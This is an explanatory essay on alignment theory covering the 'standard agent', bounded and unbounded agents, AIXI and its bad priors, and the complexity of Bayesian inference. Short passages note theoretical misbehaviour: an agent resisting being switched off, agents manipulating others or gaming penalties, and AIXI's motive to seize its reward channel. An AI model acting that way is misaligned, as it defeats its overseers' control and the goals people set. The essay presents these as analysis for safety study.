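# The standard agent and the bounded agent in alignment theory

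## What the standard agent is

The standard agent is the decision-maker that AI alignment theorists assume when they reason about advanced artificial intelligence. Alignment theory is the study of how to build very capable AI systems that still do what their makers want. A standard agent has beliefs in the form of probabilities and preferences in the form of numbers, and it chooses actions based on the outcomes it expects. It has limited resources and is itself a physical object in a world it shares with other agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky listed these features in *Standard agent properties*, last revised in December 2015.

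Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to work on alignment, wrote the list for Arbital, a website that its founders hoped would succeed Wikipedia. Arbital ended in 2017. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team behind the forum LessWrong later worked with MIRI to move the public pages there, including about a quarter of a million words by Yudkowsky. The list is about a page of bullet points, with links in place of arguments.

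Its purpose is clearest from the parent page, Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, which deals with machines powerful enough to need special safety thinking and to matter on the largest scale. The claim that a machine will try to stop people from switching it off requires a machine that knows it runs on hardware with an off-switch, can work out that its goals fare worse once it is off, and chooses actions by their consequences. In the broad usage of AI research, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts thermostats and nations among the examples, but a thermostat will not resist being switched off. Yudkowsky's list spells out what a theorist has to add to "perceives and acts" before making arguments like the one about the off-switch.

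A program could be intelligent without being a standard agent. Arbital has a separate entry for "advanced nonagents", hypothetical programs with great cognitive power that do not follow the agent's loop of observing, learning, modelling consequences, acting and observing again.

The standard agent has limited computing power, although its name suggests the perfectly rational chooser of an economics textbook. The first heading on Yudkowsky's list is "Boundedly rational agents", and under it he grants that the ideal method of learning takes too much computing power and that no realistic agent can examine every possible action. The opposite of a bounded agent is an unbounded agent, an idealisation with unlimited computation.

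LessWrong's page on *Bounded Rationality* treats it as a type of rationality, an account of why some way of thinking is the best that an agent with limited resources and knowledge can do. "Boundedly rational" does not mean "somewhat irrational". Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea called bounded optimality. An agent is boundedly optimal if its program does at least as well in its task environment as any other program its machine could run.

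### Beliefs, preferences and choice

A small example illustrates the properties in the first group. A courier has to deliver a parcel and can take one of two roads. Road A takes 30 minutes if it is clear and 90 if it is flooded. Road B always takes 50 minutes. The courier thinks the probability of a flood on road A is 0.3.

That number is a belief, and the first property of a standard agent is that its beliefs form a probabilistic model of the world. The agent assigns probabilities to the ways things might be, here 0.3 to "flooded" and 0.7 to "clear", rather than sorting claims into true and false. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it sees some piece of evidence.

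A standard agent also has preferences over events or states of the world. A utility function can express them by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If the courier cares only about speed, the utility of a trip can be minus the number of minutes it takes. A reader of Arbital's *Standard agent properties* observed that this description of preferences also covers an agent that cares only about its own sensor readings, since those are states of the world too.

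Choice brings the beliefs and the preferences together. The agent is consequentialist, which in this field means only that it evaluates actions by their expected consequences; the term carries no commitment to the ethical theory of the same name. For each action the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility. On road A the courier's average time is

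0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 90 = 48 minutes,

so the expected utility of road A is −48 and that of road B is −50. Road A wins, narrowly.

Yudkowsky insists that the preferences be quantitative and not merely ordered, and the example shows why. Suppose road A took 120 minutes when flooded instead of 90. The courier would still rank a clear road A first, then road B, then a flooded road A. But road A would now average 57 minutes, making road B the better choice. A ranking can't reflect this change because it contains no quantities to multiply by the 0.3 chance of a flood.

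Utility need not track minutes or money either. If the parcel is worthless after an hour and equally good at any time before that, the courier should give every delivery within the hour a utility of 1 and every later one a utility of 0. Road A then scores 0.7 and road B scores 1, so the courier should take road B, even though it is slower on average. In Russell's history of the idea, Antoine Arnauld proposed maximising the expected value of the outcome in the seventeenth century, and Daniel Bernoulli redefined value in the eighteenth as an internal quantity, utility, rather than an external one such as money. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions can be viewed as maximising expected utility. One of these conditions is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X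 to Z.

The courier compares two roads, but a real town offers thousands of routes, and the courier could also wait an hour or phone a colleague who lives across the river. Yudkowsky notes that bounded agents can find the literal maximum of expected utility only in very simple cases. In other cases, they choose among the options they have managed to consider.

Learning is the next property: the agent updates its model when sensory information comes in. Before setting off, the courier checks a water gauge beside road A. When the road is flooded, the gauge gives a warning with probability 0.8. When the road is clear, it gives a false warning with probability 0.2. Today it gives a warning. Bayes' rule, the law of probability for revising beliefs on new evidence, tells the courier how far to move:

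P(flood | warning) = P(warning | flood) × P(flood) / P(warning)

The vertical bar means "given". A warning can come from a real flood (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24) or be a false alarm on a clear road (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14), so its total probability is 0.38. The probability of a flood given the warning is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. Road A now averages about 68 minutes, so road B is the better choice.

If the gauge had given no warning, the same rule would have lowered the probability of a flood to about 0.10 and road A's average to about 36 minutes. The courier can choose a policy in advance, which is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations and actions. Only one observation matters here, so the policy is to take road B after a warning and road A otherwise. A courier who follows it averages about 41 minutes, compared with 48 for one who always takes road A.

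Bayesian inference, which applies Bayes' rule to everything the agent observes, is the ideal method of updating. Yudkowsky adds that a bounded agent must use a substitute that needs less computation. He also notes that people usually assume, without saying so, that the agent's prior favours simpler hypotheses, a form of Occam's razor. Without that assumption, requiring Bayesian inference hardly constrains what the agent ends up believing.

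On one theory, the gauge warns with the same probabilities today as it always has. On a rival theory, it did so until yesterday, but from today it mostly warns when the road is clear. Both theories fit every past reading equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds where the prior put them. A courier who starts out confident enough in the rival theory will take today's warning as good news about road A without breaking any rule of probability. The problem is the courier's prior. A reader of the Arbital copy asked whether the prior has to penalise complexity, or whether any consistent rule for choosing priors would do. The list requires only "some equivalent" of such a penalty, which leaves some room for other rules.

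The last item in the group is that the agent acts in real time in a noisy and uncertain environment. The environment is noisy because the gauge sometimes gives false alarms and sometimes misses floods. Real time means the water may keep rising while the courier does the arithmetic.

At the end of this first group, Yudkowsky links to two arguments for expecting powerful AI systems to fit the description. *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, by Yudkowsky and Bagiński, argues that these systems will have undergone heavy optimisation. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that such optimisation removes visible violations of the rules of probability and expected utility. Yudkowsky claims that sufficiently intelligent agents will *appear to us* as boundedly rational agents "in some sense", which is much weaker than claiming that they contain a table of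 probabilities and a utility function.

### Scarce resources and other agents

The second group describes what Yudkowsky calls economic agents, which achieve their goals by allocating limited resources efficiently. These include time and money, and Yudkowsky adds negentropy, roughly the physical order that a system can use up to do work. The label has little to do with taking part in markets, and the reader who commented on Arbital suggested that "homo economicus" might be more accurate. When something blocks the way to a goal, an economic agent looks for another way to reach it. It predicts what other agents will do and, depending on its own goals, tries to coordinate with them, manipulate them or hinder them. It also responds to penalties and rewards by planning, which may include dodging a penalty or collecting a reward in ways the designers of the incentives never thought of.

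Most of this follows from the first group once the world contains scarcity and other agents. A courier who chooses by expected consequences and has one tank of fuel will save fuel without a separate instinct for thrift. If the company starts fining couriers for speeding, the courier will treat the fine as one more possible consequence and also take into account where the speed cameras are. Listing these behaviours separately is still useful because they are the ones that people who build or supervise such an agent would run into.

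### An agent made of ordinary matter

The third group is naturalistic agents, which many later writers call embedded agents. A naturalistic agent sits inside a larger universe and is made of the same material as everything else in it. Its uncertainty about its environment is therefore uncertainty about which universe contains it, or what physical arrangement produces the data from its senses and introspection. Some of its actions could alter its own sensors, its actuators (the parts it acts with) or the hardware it computes on. If it is powerful enough, it may build other agents or extend its thinking onto outside computers. Its sensing, thinking and acting may be spread over many places, times and kinds of hardware rather than contained in a small robot body.

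A Cartesian agent, by contrast, is separated from the world by an imaginary boundary, except for an input channel and an output channel. The courier's calculation above implicitly relied on such a boundary, because it allowed for the flood to lengthen the trip but not to get into the phone the courier was using to work out the route. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the obstacles to a theory of good reasoning for agents without such a boundary.

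The group is slightly ambiguous. The commenter on Arbital read "naturalistic" as describing the agent's situation, not its beliefs, so a being made of atoms that believed it was an immaterial soul would still count. That reading fits the first item, which is about what the agent consists of. It fits the second badly, because there Yudkowsky describes what the agent is uncertain about, and a convinced dualist would frame the question differently. An AI system could easily meet the first condition, as every program run on a computer does, without meeting the second.

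### Bounded and unbounded

The limits that run through the first group have a short page of their own. Yudkowsky, in *Bounded agent*, last edited in March 2016, defines a bounded agent as one that operates under realistic conditions and resource constraints, and gives the conditions one after another:

- It has realistic amounts of computing power, working memory and disk space.
- It acts in real time, so the outside world carries on while it deliberates.
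- It lacks perfect knowledge of its environment.
- Its sensors are noisy, so it has to infer what is probably out there.
- It can affect the environment only through its motor outputs, meaning whatever it has for hands.
- Its environment is bigger than it is, and the agent cannot simulate the whole of it in a realistic amount of time.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes similar limits in every thinker with a body: the senses have limited resolution, processing has a maximum speed and memory is imperfect. Philosophers accept that these limits exist but disagree about how far they should shape a theory of what rational agents ought to do.

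For the first condition, Yudkowsky sets the limit at whatever fits into one Hubble volume, a region about the size of the observable universe, so a computer as large as a galaxy would qualify. The condition rules out only computers that are physically impossible, and it allows ones that no laboratory could afford.

The condition about motor outputs is weaker than the Cartesian boundary, though the two can sound alike. It rules out changing the world by wishing, but leaves open whether the agent's outputs, or anything else in the environment, can alter the machinery that produces those outputs.

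"Unbounded" has two meanings because "bounded" came to stand for everything realistic. In the narrower sense, an unbounded agent has unlimited computation. In the looser sense, it works in an unrealistic setting. A setting is unrealistic if the agent knows its environment perfectly, can simulate all of it, or stands outside it, or if the environment waits each turn until the agent has finished thinking.

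An agent can be unbounded in one sense and not in the other. A chess program on a laptop has modest computing power, but its setting is unrealistic, since it knows the rules of its world completely and the pieces stay put while it searches. If the courier had an infinitely fast computer in the same town, it could immediately work out everything that the gauge and the weather records imply. But if those records do not settle whether water covers road A this morning, more computation will not settle it either, and the courier still has to weigh 30 minutes against 90. AIXI, the formal agent Marcus Hutter designed to maximise expected reward over all computable environments, is a mixed case. It has unlimited computation and does not know which environment it is in, but that environment waits for its moves and cannot affect its workings.

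The distinction matters whenever someone argues from what an unbounded agent would do. Faster machines and better algorithms might bring real systems closer to the result if it depends on the computation, but they might not help at all if it depends on the setting.

Unlimited computation also comes in degrees. Perfect chess by exhaustive search needs only a finite computer, though one too large to physically exist. Some problems can't be solved by a finite computer of any size. The best known is the halting problem, which is to find a general method for telling whether any given program will ever stop. Arbital's *Hypercomputer* reserves the term for an imaginary machine that could solve such problems, and lists AIXI among the programs that would need one. Nobody expects to build a hypercomputer, but theorists use the idea to study what an impossible program would do if it ran.

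### Two other meanings of "agent" and "standard"

Computer scientists were arguing over the word "agent" long before Arbital existed. *Intelligent agents*, a 1995 survey by Wooldridge and Jennings, offered a definition that many people in software still use. In its weak form, an agent is a computer system that operates without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents in a shared language, responds promptly to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. A fairly simple background process could qualify. The definition doesn't require probabilities or utilities, or specify how the system should choose between two goals. A standard agent, by contrast, has to predict other agents but doesn't need to share a language with them.

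The survey also describes a stronger usage, which appears in an early web version under the title *A Stronger Notion of Agency* (1994). In this usage, researchers describe or build the system in terms of mental states such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. This is closer to Yudkowsky's list, but it doesn't require that beliefs have degrees or that intentions come from weighing expected consequences.

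The standard agent is more likely to be confused with the "standard model" of AI, Russell's term for an approach in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Examples include a route-finder that minimises travel time and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error a policy that maximises its expected total reward. Russell thinks this approach will become untenable as machines grow more capable, because people cannot specify what they want completely and correctly. He proposes instead building machines that are uncertain about the true objective.

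Russell's standard model is about where the objective comes from. Yudkowsky's list doesn't cover that, and an agent whose utility function arose by accident in training would fit it as well as one whose designers wrote the function by hand. So someone can reject the standard model and keep the standard agent. A machine of the kind Russell favours would assign probabilities to what people might want, revise them as it watched what people do, and choose the action with the best expected result. In the courier's case, it would be unsure whether the customer cares about average speed or the one-hour deadline, and would take that doubt into account along with the doubt about the flood.

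## The ideal agent with unlimited computation

The courier weighed two hypotheses about one road. An agent with unlimited computation could do the same calculation over every hypothesis a computer program can express, and over every plan it could follow until the end of its life. Ray Solomonoff published a theory of belief along these lines in 1964. Marcus Hutter extended it to action in 2000 with AIXI, which is still the usual formal model of an ideal agent.

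Someone must still give an agent with unlimited computation a prior and preferences that specify how much it values each outcome.

### Why Bayes' rule needs a prior that favours simplicity

Suppose an agent has seen ten binary digits, 0101010101, and has to predict the eleventh. It has no view about which sequences are more likely, so it starts by treating all 2,048 possible eleven-digit sequences as equally probable. It then uses Bayes' rule to eliminate every sequence that doesn't begin with the ten digits it saw. The two that remain, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1, are still equally probable. The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly but has learned nothing about the next digit, and the same would be true after a million digits.

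To do better, the agent has to start out favouring "alternate forever" over "alternate ten times, then print only ones". Both hypotheses fit every past digit, so only the prior can separate them, as with the courier's two theories about the gauge. For any possible continuation, there is a hypothesis that fits the past digits and predicts that continuation.

The reader on Arbital asked whether the prior has to penalise complexity. Any prior over programs must at least penalise length eventually. There are infinitely many programs and their prior probabilities can add up to no more than 1, so at most a million of them can have a probability of one in a million or more. Beyond some length, every program must fall below that level. But whoever chooses the prior can still decide which programs get the most probability, and most of AIXI's troubles come from that freedom.

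Solomonoff's choice was to halve a program's weight for every extra bit of length. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write his prior as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p for which U(p) begins with x.

Here x is the data so far, written as a string of binary digits. U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. U(p) is what it prints when it runs the program p, and |p| is the length of p in bits. A 3-bit program that prints the data adds 1/8 to the sum, and a 10-bit program adds 1/1,024. M(x) is also the probability that U's output begins with x when its program is generated by coin flips, since any particular string of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n).

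The agent predicts the next digit by comparing M for the two possible continuations of the data. The probability that the next digit is 0 is M(x0)/M(x), where x0 is the data with a 0 added at the end. In the example, the program that switches to ones has to include an instruction to switch and specify where. If that takes eight more bits, the program starts with 1/256 of the weight of the one that alternates forever. Solomonoff's agent keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and gives simpler ones more weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the first rule to Epicurus and the second to William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis.

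If the data come from a computable probability distribution, one whose probabilities some program can calculate, the agent's predictions converge to the correct ones. Even a predictor that knows the true distribution will make some mistakes if the data are noisy. If it makes E mistakes on average, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a term that grows like the square root of E, so the excess becomes a smaller share of the total as E grows.

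Program length depends on the machine, just as the length of a text depends on the language. This has a limited effect on prediction, because a program written for one universal machine runs on another with a fixed translator in front of it. Changing machines therefore changes program lengths, and the guarantee on the number of errors, by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls such results invariance theorems and discusses the lack of one for AIXI.

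### Why a ranking is too little to choose by

An agent with unlimited computation also needs quantitative preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, and must choose between B for certain and a gamble with an even chance of A or C. If its utilities for A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, the gamble is worth 5 and the agent should take B. If they are 10, 1 and 0, the gamble is still worth 5 but B is worth only 1, so the agent should gamble. The ranking is the same in both cases, so no amount of computation can determine the right choice from the ranking alone.

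The relative spacing of the utilities determines which gambles the agent will accept. If outcomes A, B and C have utilities of 10, 9 and 0, the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with a probability of 90 per cent and C otherwise. If B's utility were 1, the agent would be indifferent when the probability of A was 10 per cent. Doubling all three utilities, or adding 100 to each, would not change any of the agent's choices. In AIXI, the numbers come from outside the agent, as rewards.

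### AIXI in one line

AIXI's life consists of cycles. In each one it acts, and its environment answers with an observation and a reward. Hutter gives the simplest version of the agent as a single formula for the action in cycle k:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q: U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after max, argmax and Σ hold whatever that operation ranges over. The symbols are these:

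- k is the present cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- a is an action, o is an observation such as a camera image, and r is a reward, a number that arrives with the observation.
- q is a program that stands for one possible environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards.
- U is the universal machine that runs q.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of that environment in the prior.
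- The condition after the colon keeps only those programs that would print exactly this sequence of observations and rewards in response to these actions.
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the end.
- Σ(oₖrₖ) adds up the results over everything the agent might perceive in cycle k.
- max(aₘ) takes the value of the best action in cycle m, and argmax(aₖ) returns the best action itself.

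The last sum updates on evidence as Bayes' rule does. It excludes every program that would have printed something other than what AIXI has seen, and leaves the weights of the rest unchanged. These weights don't add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total wouldn't change which action AIXI chooses. All the programs are deterministic, but this loses no generality, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

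The maximums and sums alternate because AIXI sees the result of each action before choosing the next. It therefore computes a full policy, which specifies a best action for every possible sequence of results.

Suppose that exactly two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 3 bits long and the other 6 bits. (In reality infinitely many always fit.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/64, which makes their shares of the total 8/9 and 1/9. One cycle is left. Action a pays 1 if the 3-bit program is the true environment and nothing otherwise, while action b pays only if the 6-bit program is true. If b's prize is 5, the expected rewards are

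a: 8/9 × 1 ≈ 0.89
b: 1/9 × 5 ≈ 0.56

and AIXI chooses a. Raise b's prize to 9 and its expected reward becomes 1, so AIXI chooses b, although it still thinks the 3-bit program eight times as likely. The tie comes at a prize of 8. Three extra bits cost a hypothesis a factor of eight in credibility, and a prize eight times as large makes up for it.

AIXI may experiment when it has more cycles left. In a modified version of the example, a gives a reward of 1 under either program, while b gives 5 under the 6-bit program and 0 under the 3-bit one. With one cycle left, a is clearly better. With three left, always choosing a gives a total of 3. Choosing b first reveals which program is true. With probability 8/9, AIXI gets nothing from b, then switches to a and collects 2. With probability 1/9, it gets 5 three times. The average is 31/9, or about 3.4, so AIXI tries b. The formula has no separate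 instruction to explore. AIXI tries b because its later choices can depend on the result.

### What AIXI can provably do

Leike and Hutter set out the assumptions behind the theorems about AIXI. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. (The prizes of 5 and 9 fit this after dividing every reward by 9.) The agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with its reward. Future rewards have a finite total value, because the agent either has a fixed lifetime or discounts the distant future. The environment must be one of those in the prior, which includes every environment a program can simulate. Under these assumptions, a best policy exists.

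AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour. As its history grows, the reward it expects from its policy converges to the reward the policy actually brings. This guarantee doesn't cover actions that AIXI never takes. For example, a courier who took road B every day would learn exactly what to expect from it, but could hold a mistaken belief about road A forever.

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. It gets the highest possible score on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by the simplicity prior. This score is less impressive than it sounds because, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises this average.

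A stronger result holds in some narrower classes of environment. An agent that plans as AIXI does will eventually perform as well as one that knew the environment from the start, provided it can always recover from its mistakes and looks far enough ahead.

No agent can do well in every computable environment, even with unlimited computation. In one environment, pressing the left button in the first cycle brings a reward of 1 forever, and pressing the right button brings 0 forever. In another, the rewards are swapped. The agent has to press a button before it has any evidence about which environment it is in, so whichever it chooses, it gets 0 forever in one of them. AIXI can be the best agent only relative to a prior, so the choice of prior matters a lot.

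### Bad priors

In 2012 Hutter presented AIXI as a complete theory, given "any reasonable U", where U is a universal machine. Each choice of U yields its own prior. Three years later he and Jan Leike showed that a few of these priors make AIXI useless, even though all of them give every computable environment some weight.

The worst is the dogmatic prior, which can make AIXI stick to any computable policy, such as pressing the same button forever, as long as the policy's expected value is high enough. Leike and Hutter build this prior by putting most of the weight on a hell world and a little on AIXI's ordinary prior. The hell world behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but pays 0 forever after the agent first deviates, which they call going to hell. If the weights are 10/11 and 1/11, deviating has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09,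 because it earns nothing in the hell world and at most 1 otherwise. AIXI therefore sticks to the policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above 0.1.

AIXI never finds out that the threat was empty, because the two worlds look identical to an agent that doesn't deviate. The shares stay at 10/11 and 1/11 forever, and AIXI behaves rationally given what it believes.

The dogma can make AIXI do worse than chance. Suppose AIXI gets a reward for every binary digit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third digit right. AIXI will follow that policy and score 1/3, while random guessing would score 1/2 on average. Faced with a row of slot machines, it can get stuck on any machine with a positive average payout. AIXI does predict well if it values only the next reward, because threats about the future then can't deter it.

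Under the indifference prior, every policy is optimal for an AIXI with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. The universal machine uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. All scramblings have equal weight, so when AIXI averages over them, every action has the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer and each lifetime requires a different machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", under which AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, takes no action.

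A strange universal machine does only limited harm to Solomonoff's predictor but unlimited harm to AIXI. The predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so a bad hypothesis keeps losing weight. AIXI sees only the results of its own actions, so if its prior leads it to avoid an action, it never gets the evidence that would have shown the action was safe.

These priors also undermine the optimality results. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter measure when the measure uses a different machine. Conversely, any given computable policy, even doing nothing, scores very close to the maximum for some choice of machine.

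Pareto optimality is an even weaker standard, because every policy meets it, as Leike and Hutter prove. Suppose a rival outperforms a foolish agent in some environment. The two must then act differently after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the foolish agent's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well everywhere. Even an agent that always presses the same button is therefore Pareto optimal, so AIXI's Pareto optimality is no reason to prefer it.

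Bad machines are hard to rule out by allowing only "natural" ones. One possible test of naturalness is that translating between the candidate machine and an agreed reference machine takes few extra bits, but a dogmatic machine can pass it. If the dogmatic threshold is 0.001 instead of 0.1, a translator for running the reference machine's programs on the dogmatic machine needs only about 10 bits. A translator in the other direction has to include a description of the dogma, but a simple dogma has a short description. The test also needs someone to choose the reference machine, which is the original problem again. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to single out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution.

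Leike and Hutter designed these priors to make AIXI behave badly, and nobody has shown that it would behave this way with a universal machine based on an ordinary programming language. But their results remove the guarantee that it wouldn't. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", which seems right, because it specifies what to do given a prior, and the theorems don't show that the prior is a good one.

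Adding exploration helps. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp sometimes acts to gain information instead of reward, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine it uses. To achieve this, it must take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The standard of success is also odd, because it compares the agent with the best that anyone could do from its current position. An agent caught in a trap it can't escape still meets the standard if it does as well as possible there.

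Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use a stricter standard, under which the shortfall must eventually stay small at every moment instead of only on average. An earlier theorem shows that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee a final shortfall below a quarter of the reward scale in every computable environment. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, acts at random a small fraction of the time. Otherwise it predicts the total reward that would follow each available action and takes the one with the highest prediction, without modelling the environment or planning. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can get its shortfall below any chosen level, provided its hypotheses include the truth about the rewards its own behaviour will bring. Like Lattimore's agent, AIQI could still meet its standard after falling into a pit.

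### How uncomputable AIXI is

No ordinary computer could run AIXI, even with endless time and memory. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for every universal machine.

Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's actions. Then a computable environment could run a copy of that program, giving the agent a reward of 0 for as long as it does what the copy does, and 1 forever once it does anything else. Because this environment is computable, it has some positive weight w in AIXI's prior. In this environment, AIXI follows its own policy and always receives 0. Since AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour, the reward it expects falls towards 0 and eventually below w. But deviating has an expected value of at least w, because the environment that rewards deviation started with weight w and has matched every observation since. AIXI should therefore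 deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction, so no program can calculate AIXI's actions.

Mathematicians also distinguish degrees of uncomputability. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can print a series of estimates that converge on the right answer, though no one can tell when an estimate is close enough. Solomonoff's predictions are limit-computable because a computer can run all programs side by side and add 2^(−|p|) to its estimate of M(x) whenever some program p prints x. Quantities that are not even limit-computable require a hypercomputer. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal must be at least limit-computable to guide practical research.

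Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable in 2012, but the later paper finds two obstacles. The first is ties, because a program can eventually confirm that two actions differ in value but can run forever without confirming that they are equal. The second affects agents with an infinite future. Some programs in the prior stop producing output, which ends the environment, and Hutter's original formula for an infinite future counts rewards only if the environment never ends. If action α brings a reward of 1 and then the end of the environment, while action β brings 0.01 and then zero reward forever, an agent using that formula picks β.

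Two changes to the agent remove these obstacles. It can settle for an action whose value is within some small margin of the best, which makes exact ties irrelevant. It can also count all the rewards it receives, whether or not the environment later ends. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI with these two changes is limit-computable, even with an infinite future. A real computer could then approach the ideal with enough time, though it could not know how close it was. In practice, according to *From AGI to ASI*, brute-force methods need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to make steady gains on the Legg–Hutter measure.

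### AIXI and the standard agent's list

AIXI meets all of Yudkowsky's requirements for the beliefs and choices of a boundedly rational agent, but has no limits on its computation. It assigns a probability to every computable hypothesis, favouring simpler ones, and updates by exact Bayesian inference. It is consequentialist and compares every possible option, whereas a bounded agent compares only those it has thought of.

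AIXI's preferences fit the description of the standard agent less well. The standard agent has a utility function over events or states of the world, whereas AIXI maximises a number it receives through its input channel. If a delivery company gave AIXI a reward each time the customer's phone registered a parcel, AIXI would value the delivery only as a means to the reward, and would therefore have a motive to seize the reward channel. The list allows for agents with preferences only about their own inputs, so AIXI is a special case of what it describes. But many of the goals people would want to give an AI system are about the world outside it.

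Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, loosen this restriction. Their generalised AIXI can have a utility function over whole histories of actions and percepts, with or without rewards. This requires a choice about how to treat hypotheses that stop predicting partway through. One can treat the gap as a chance that the agent dies, in which case someone has to assign a utility to histories that break off, or as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for interpreting the gap as death. Either way, a history contains only what the agent did and perceived, so two worlds that produce the same history get the same utility, even if the parcel arrived in only one of them.

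AIXI would save fuel, work around obstacles and plan for penalties, because many of the programs in its prior describe worlds where these things matter. But it never has to limit its computation. The environment doesn't change while AIXI calculates, and calculating uses no resources, so unlike the courier, it doesn't have to worry that the road will flood before it finishes. AIXI can predict other agents if they are computable, but another AIXI is not, so no program in its prior describes one exactly.

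AIXI has none of the list's naturalistic properties. It is a Cartesian agent, and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls agents of this sort "decoupled". A naturalistic agent is uncertain about which universe contains it, whereas AIXI is uncertain about which program it is interacting with. AIXI's prior contains no program that computes AIXI itself.

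## Believing with limited computation and memory

The courier applied Bayes' rule to one unknown, whether road A was flooded, and one gauge. A real town has many stretches of road, and water on one makes water on its neighbours more likely. The textbook way to handle this is a joint distribution, a table with a probability for every combination of flooded and clear stretches. With 30 stretches, the table has 2^30 entries, or about a billion, which a laptop can store. With 300, it has about 2 × 10^90. Yudkowsky's definition lets a bounded agent have a computer as big as the observable universe, but that computer couldn't hold the table, because the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

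### Why inference is hard even without the table

A Bayesian network, or belief network, takes far less memory. For each variable, it stores only that variable's probabilities given the few others that influence it directly. If no stretch of road depends directly on more than three others, each needs at most eight numbers, so 300 stretches need at most 2,400. But the agent still has to use those numbers to calculate answers such as the probability that a bridge is under water given three warnings upstream.

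Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that this calculation is NP-hard in general. This means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. A method is fast if it runs in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

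Exact inference is at least as hard as deciding whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true. For a formula with 100 true-or-false variables, we can build a network in which each variable is a fair coin flip and a chain of simple logical steps leads from the coins to a final node that is true exactly when the formula is. The probability that this node is true equals the share of the 2^100 assignments that satisfy the formula, so it is above zero if and only if the formula has a solution. An agent that could calculate this probability would therefore know whether a solution exists.

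Approximate answers would often be good enough. The agent can get them by simulating the network many times with random draws, throwing away the runs that disagree with the evidence, and counting what happens in the rest. This works well if the evidence is common, but if the evidence has a probability of 2^(−50), the agent needs about a million billion runs to get one that matches. Dagum and Luby showed in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (1993) that no approximation method is fast in every case unless P = NP.

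These worst-case results rule out a single method that is fast on every network, but an agent may only ever meet easy networks. If the variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, the work of exact inference grows in proportion to the chain's length. Dagum and Luby (1997) point out in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* that the hardness of approximation also depends on allowing conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. The logical steps in the construction above have probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Reasoning is much easier with less extreme probabilities, such as those of a flood gauge that is wrong a fifth of the time.

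An agent may also not need explicit probabilities. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, a computer can quickly draw examples from some distributions whose probabilities it can't quickly calculate. Such an agent could generate imaginary floods in the right proportions without being able to state the chance of any of them.

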